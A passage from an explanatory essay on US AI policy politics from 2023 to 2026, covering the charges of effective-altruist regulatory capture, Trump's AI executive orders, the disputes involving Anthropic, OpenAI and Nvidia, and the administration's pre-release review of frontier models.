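Cruz did not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism in the extracts he published from this letter. He had blamed technology companies in July, censors in September, and Europeans in November. He also accused the Centre of using unemployment and inequality as reasons for regulation, and called this left-wing social policy. Many critics on the left had complained that such groups paid too little attention to these problems.

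After Trump returned to office, Cruz investigated a different kind of AI nonprofit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* is about the Future of Privacy Forum, which had received federal grants and supported a group of state legislators working on AI. Cruz objected to the forum's interest in discrimination and disparate impact. His main concern was evidently AI regulation in general, including the kind that critics of effective altruism wanted.

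### Why Trump revoked the order

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as he had promised. The 2024 Republican platform had called it a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and said it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The AI order was one of 78 presidential actions that Trump listed for revocation. He justified the whole list by criticising inflationary and illegal practices and diversity programmes, and gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order.

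Three days later he signed another order, on American leadership in AI. In it he said existing policies were barriers to innovation, and that AI systems should be free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". In its summary, the White House complained of burdensome requirements on companies. None of these documents mentions effective altruism, Open Philanthropy, Horizon or RAND.

The stories may still have helped the campaign against the order. Cruz had made them part of the Republican case, and other opponents had read them. But the opponents' stated reasons would have been enough without the stories. Republicans had called the reporting requirements an abuse of the Defense Production Act since soon after Biden signed the order, and the industry's complaint about costs did not depend on who had helped write the requirements. The diversity argument targeted the parts of the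 order about discrimination, where effective altruists had little known influence.

Vice President JD Vance came closer to the accusation of regulatory capture at an international summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and that when a large established company asked for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. His argument was about companies like OpenAI and did not depend on Open Philanthropy's involvement.

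The AI Safety Institute survived in a reduced form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) records. The institute's former director, Elizabeth Kelly, had by then joined Anthropic. Critics could cite her move as another tie between Biden's officials and the company, but she joined after leaving government, and the move doesn't show that she favoured Anthropic while in office.

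### The charge moves to Anthropic

By late 2025, complaints about effective altruists in government were more often about Anthropic than about a foundation's fellows. David Sacks, an investor who had become Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X in October that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. The company had just supported California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

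Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. This is a good answer for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but a less complete one for a future rival that grows past the threshold. Such a rival could probably afford to write a safety plan, however.

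In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had kept investments in hundreds of companies with ties to AI while advising the president on the subject. Sacks denied any conflict and said he had sold his main holdings and followed the ethics rules. The White House had given him waivers. His investments are a more direct conflict than those of a donor who funds a fellow, because Sacks himself was helping to make the policy. But they don't make his criticism of Anthropic wrong, just as Moskovitz's shares did not make Horizon's fellows wrong about AI.

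Critics in 2023 had feared that effective altruism would put the government at the service of AI companies. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a different complaint, that the movement had made Anthropic refuse to serve the government. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused the company of cloaking itself in the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and moved to designate it a supply chain risk, a label that could shut it out of military work. Anthropic said pressure would not change its position on either use, and it went to court.

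### Campaign money, subpoenas and chips

Opponents of AI regulation had meanwhile built their own well-funded network. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its leaders said it would counter people who wanted to slow AI down. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores replied that the committee opposed him because he might regulate the companies behind it, and he used the attack to raise money.

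Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action put a large AI company on the opposite side from Leading the Future, which had raised about five times more. Leading the Future's total was also nearly 40 times what Horizon had spent in its first independent year, but a fellow in a senator's office and a television advertisement influence politics so differently that the comparison is little help in judging which works better.

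OpenAI suspected that some of its nonprofit critics had a secret funder. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure, and OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised the plan. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home and that OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53. NBC News found at least seven groups that had received subpoenas.

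Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding it. Calvin said Musk was not funding Encode. It is fairly ordinary to ask who funds a group that has joined a legal dispute, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state law that wasn't part of the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the company's conduct didn't seem great. OpenAI was looking for evidence of funding from Musk, not Open Philanthropy, so this episode is only loosely related to the charge about EA funding.

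The argument over chip exports was more closely connected to the stories. In September 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposed the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks had introduced after hosting a Horizon fellow. Nobody has established that the fellow helped to shape the bill. Nvidia compared it to a Biden export rule that the company said was based on "doomer science fiction". Supporters said American buyers should not have to wait while Nvidia sold scarce chips to China. Congress left the bill out of the final defence law that December.

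Nvidia had already mocked Anthropic that spring for repeating what Nvidia called tall tales about smugglers hiding chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Anthropic maintained that the export controls were important for national security. Both companies had money at stake, because Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors if Nvidia couldn't.

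In its 2026 article on Ben Buchanan, the Washington Examiner wrote that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" that Anthropic had wanted to keep. The article seems to confuse two policies. Buchanan was known for his part in the restrictions on chip exports to China that began in 2022. The rule the administration withdrew in May 2025 came from Biden's last days in office and limited chip exports to most of the world.

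The same article links to another story, in whose headline the Examiner accuses technology donors of funding a media fellowship "shaping coverage of their pet issue". The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs the best-known programme of this kind. It pays journalists to work in newsrooms and has received money from Open Philanthropy. Tarbell says its donors have no say over what the journalists write, and the host newsrooms edit their work.

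This is almost the same arrangement as Horizon's, with an editor in place of a senator. The editor can reject bad work, but the donor has helped decide which subject gets an extra reporter. Readers can at least judge the published articles, whereas a fellow's memo to a senator stays private. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which reported Holly Elmore's accusation that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, was serving Anthropic's interests.

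### The Trump administration starts to review models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. The next month, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to have early access to the models but no power to block them. The Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models.

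Trump reportedly abandoned one version of an executive order on AI because he feared it would slow innovation. He signed another version twelve days later, on 2 June. Sacks insisted that it did not create an "FDA for AI" (the FDA is the US agency that approves medicines), according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports him, describing the order as largely extending to more federal agencies what companies were already doing. The order also put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for AI and cyber security.

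Trump's order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

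The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amounted to licensing without a law. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its description fits most of what happened. The government had taken one company's models out of public use and delayed another's before letting them go ahead. The qualifier "de facto" is still necessary because OpenAI had accepted a request that it might have been legally free to refuse, although it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

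The Trump administration finalised a framework for reviewing models in early August 2026 but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell what a model needed to pass. Biden's reporting requirements, which could not stop a release, were mild by comparison. The licensing proposals of 2023 were stronger than Biden's requirements, but they would have involved a regulator, a statute and a public process.

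Anthropic was the first company to lose public access to its models under this system. That counts against the claim that safety controls were a scheme to benefit Anthropic, particularly as the administration was fighting the company in court at the time. Because of that dispute, officials may have wanted to punish the company, so it is also hard to treat the export controls as purely a judgement about risk. According to CyberScoop, some members of Congress said they were still seeking information from the administration.

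The alarm had again begun with an announcement by Anthropic, which a defender of the capture charge could cite in reply. But Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities, and the officials who responded were mostly opponents of AI regulation with no sympathy for effective altruism. They came to want early access to powerful models for their own reasons, mainly cyber security. This makes it more plausible that some of Biden's officials had also come to want it without a donor's help. Events in 2026 can't show who actually proposed the rules in 2023.

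Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called Trump's June order "a rehash" of proposals in Biden's order, bipartisan bills and three years of intelligence legislation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). He had a partisan reason to say so, but the intelligence bills show that Congress had its own sources for these ideas.

Some Republicans wanted more information too. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina asked the White House to have CAISI resume publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He was particularly interested in the risks of Chinese models. CAISI succeeded the institute whose grants had worried the House Science Committee in 2023, when members of both parties asked the institute to do its research in the open.
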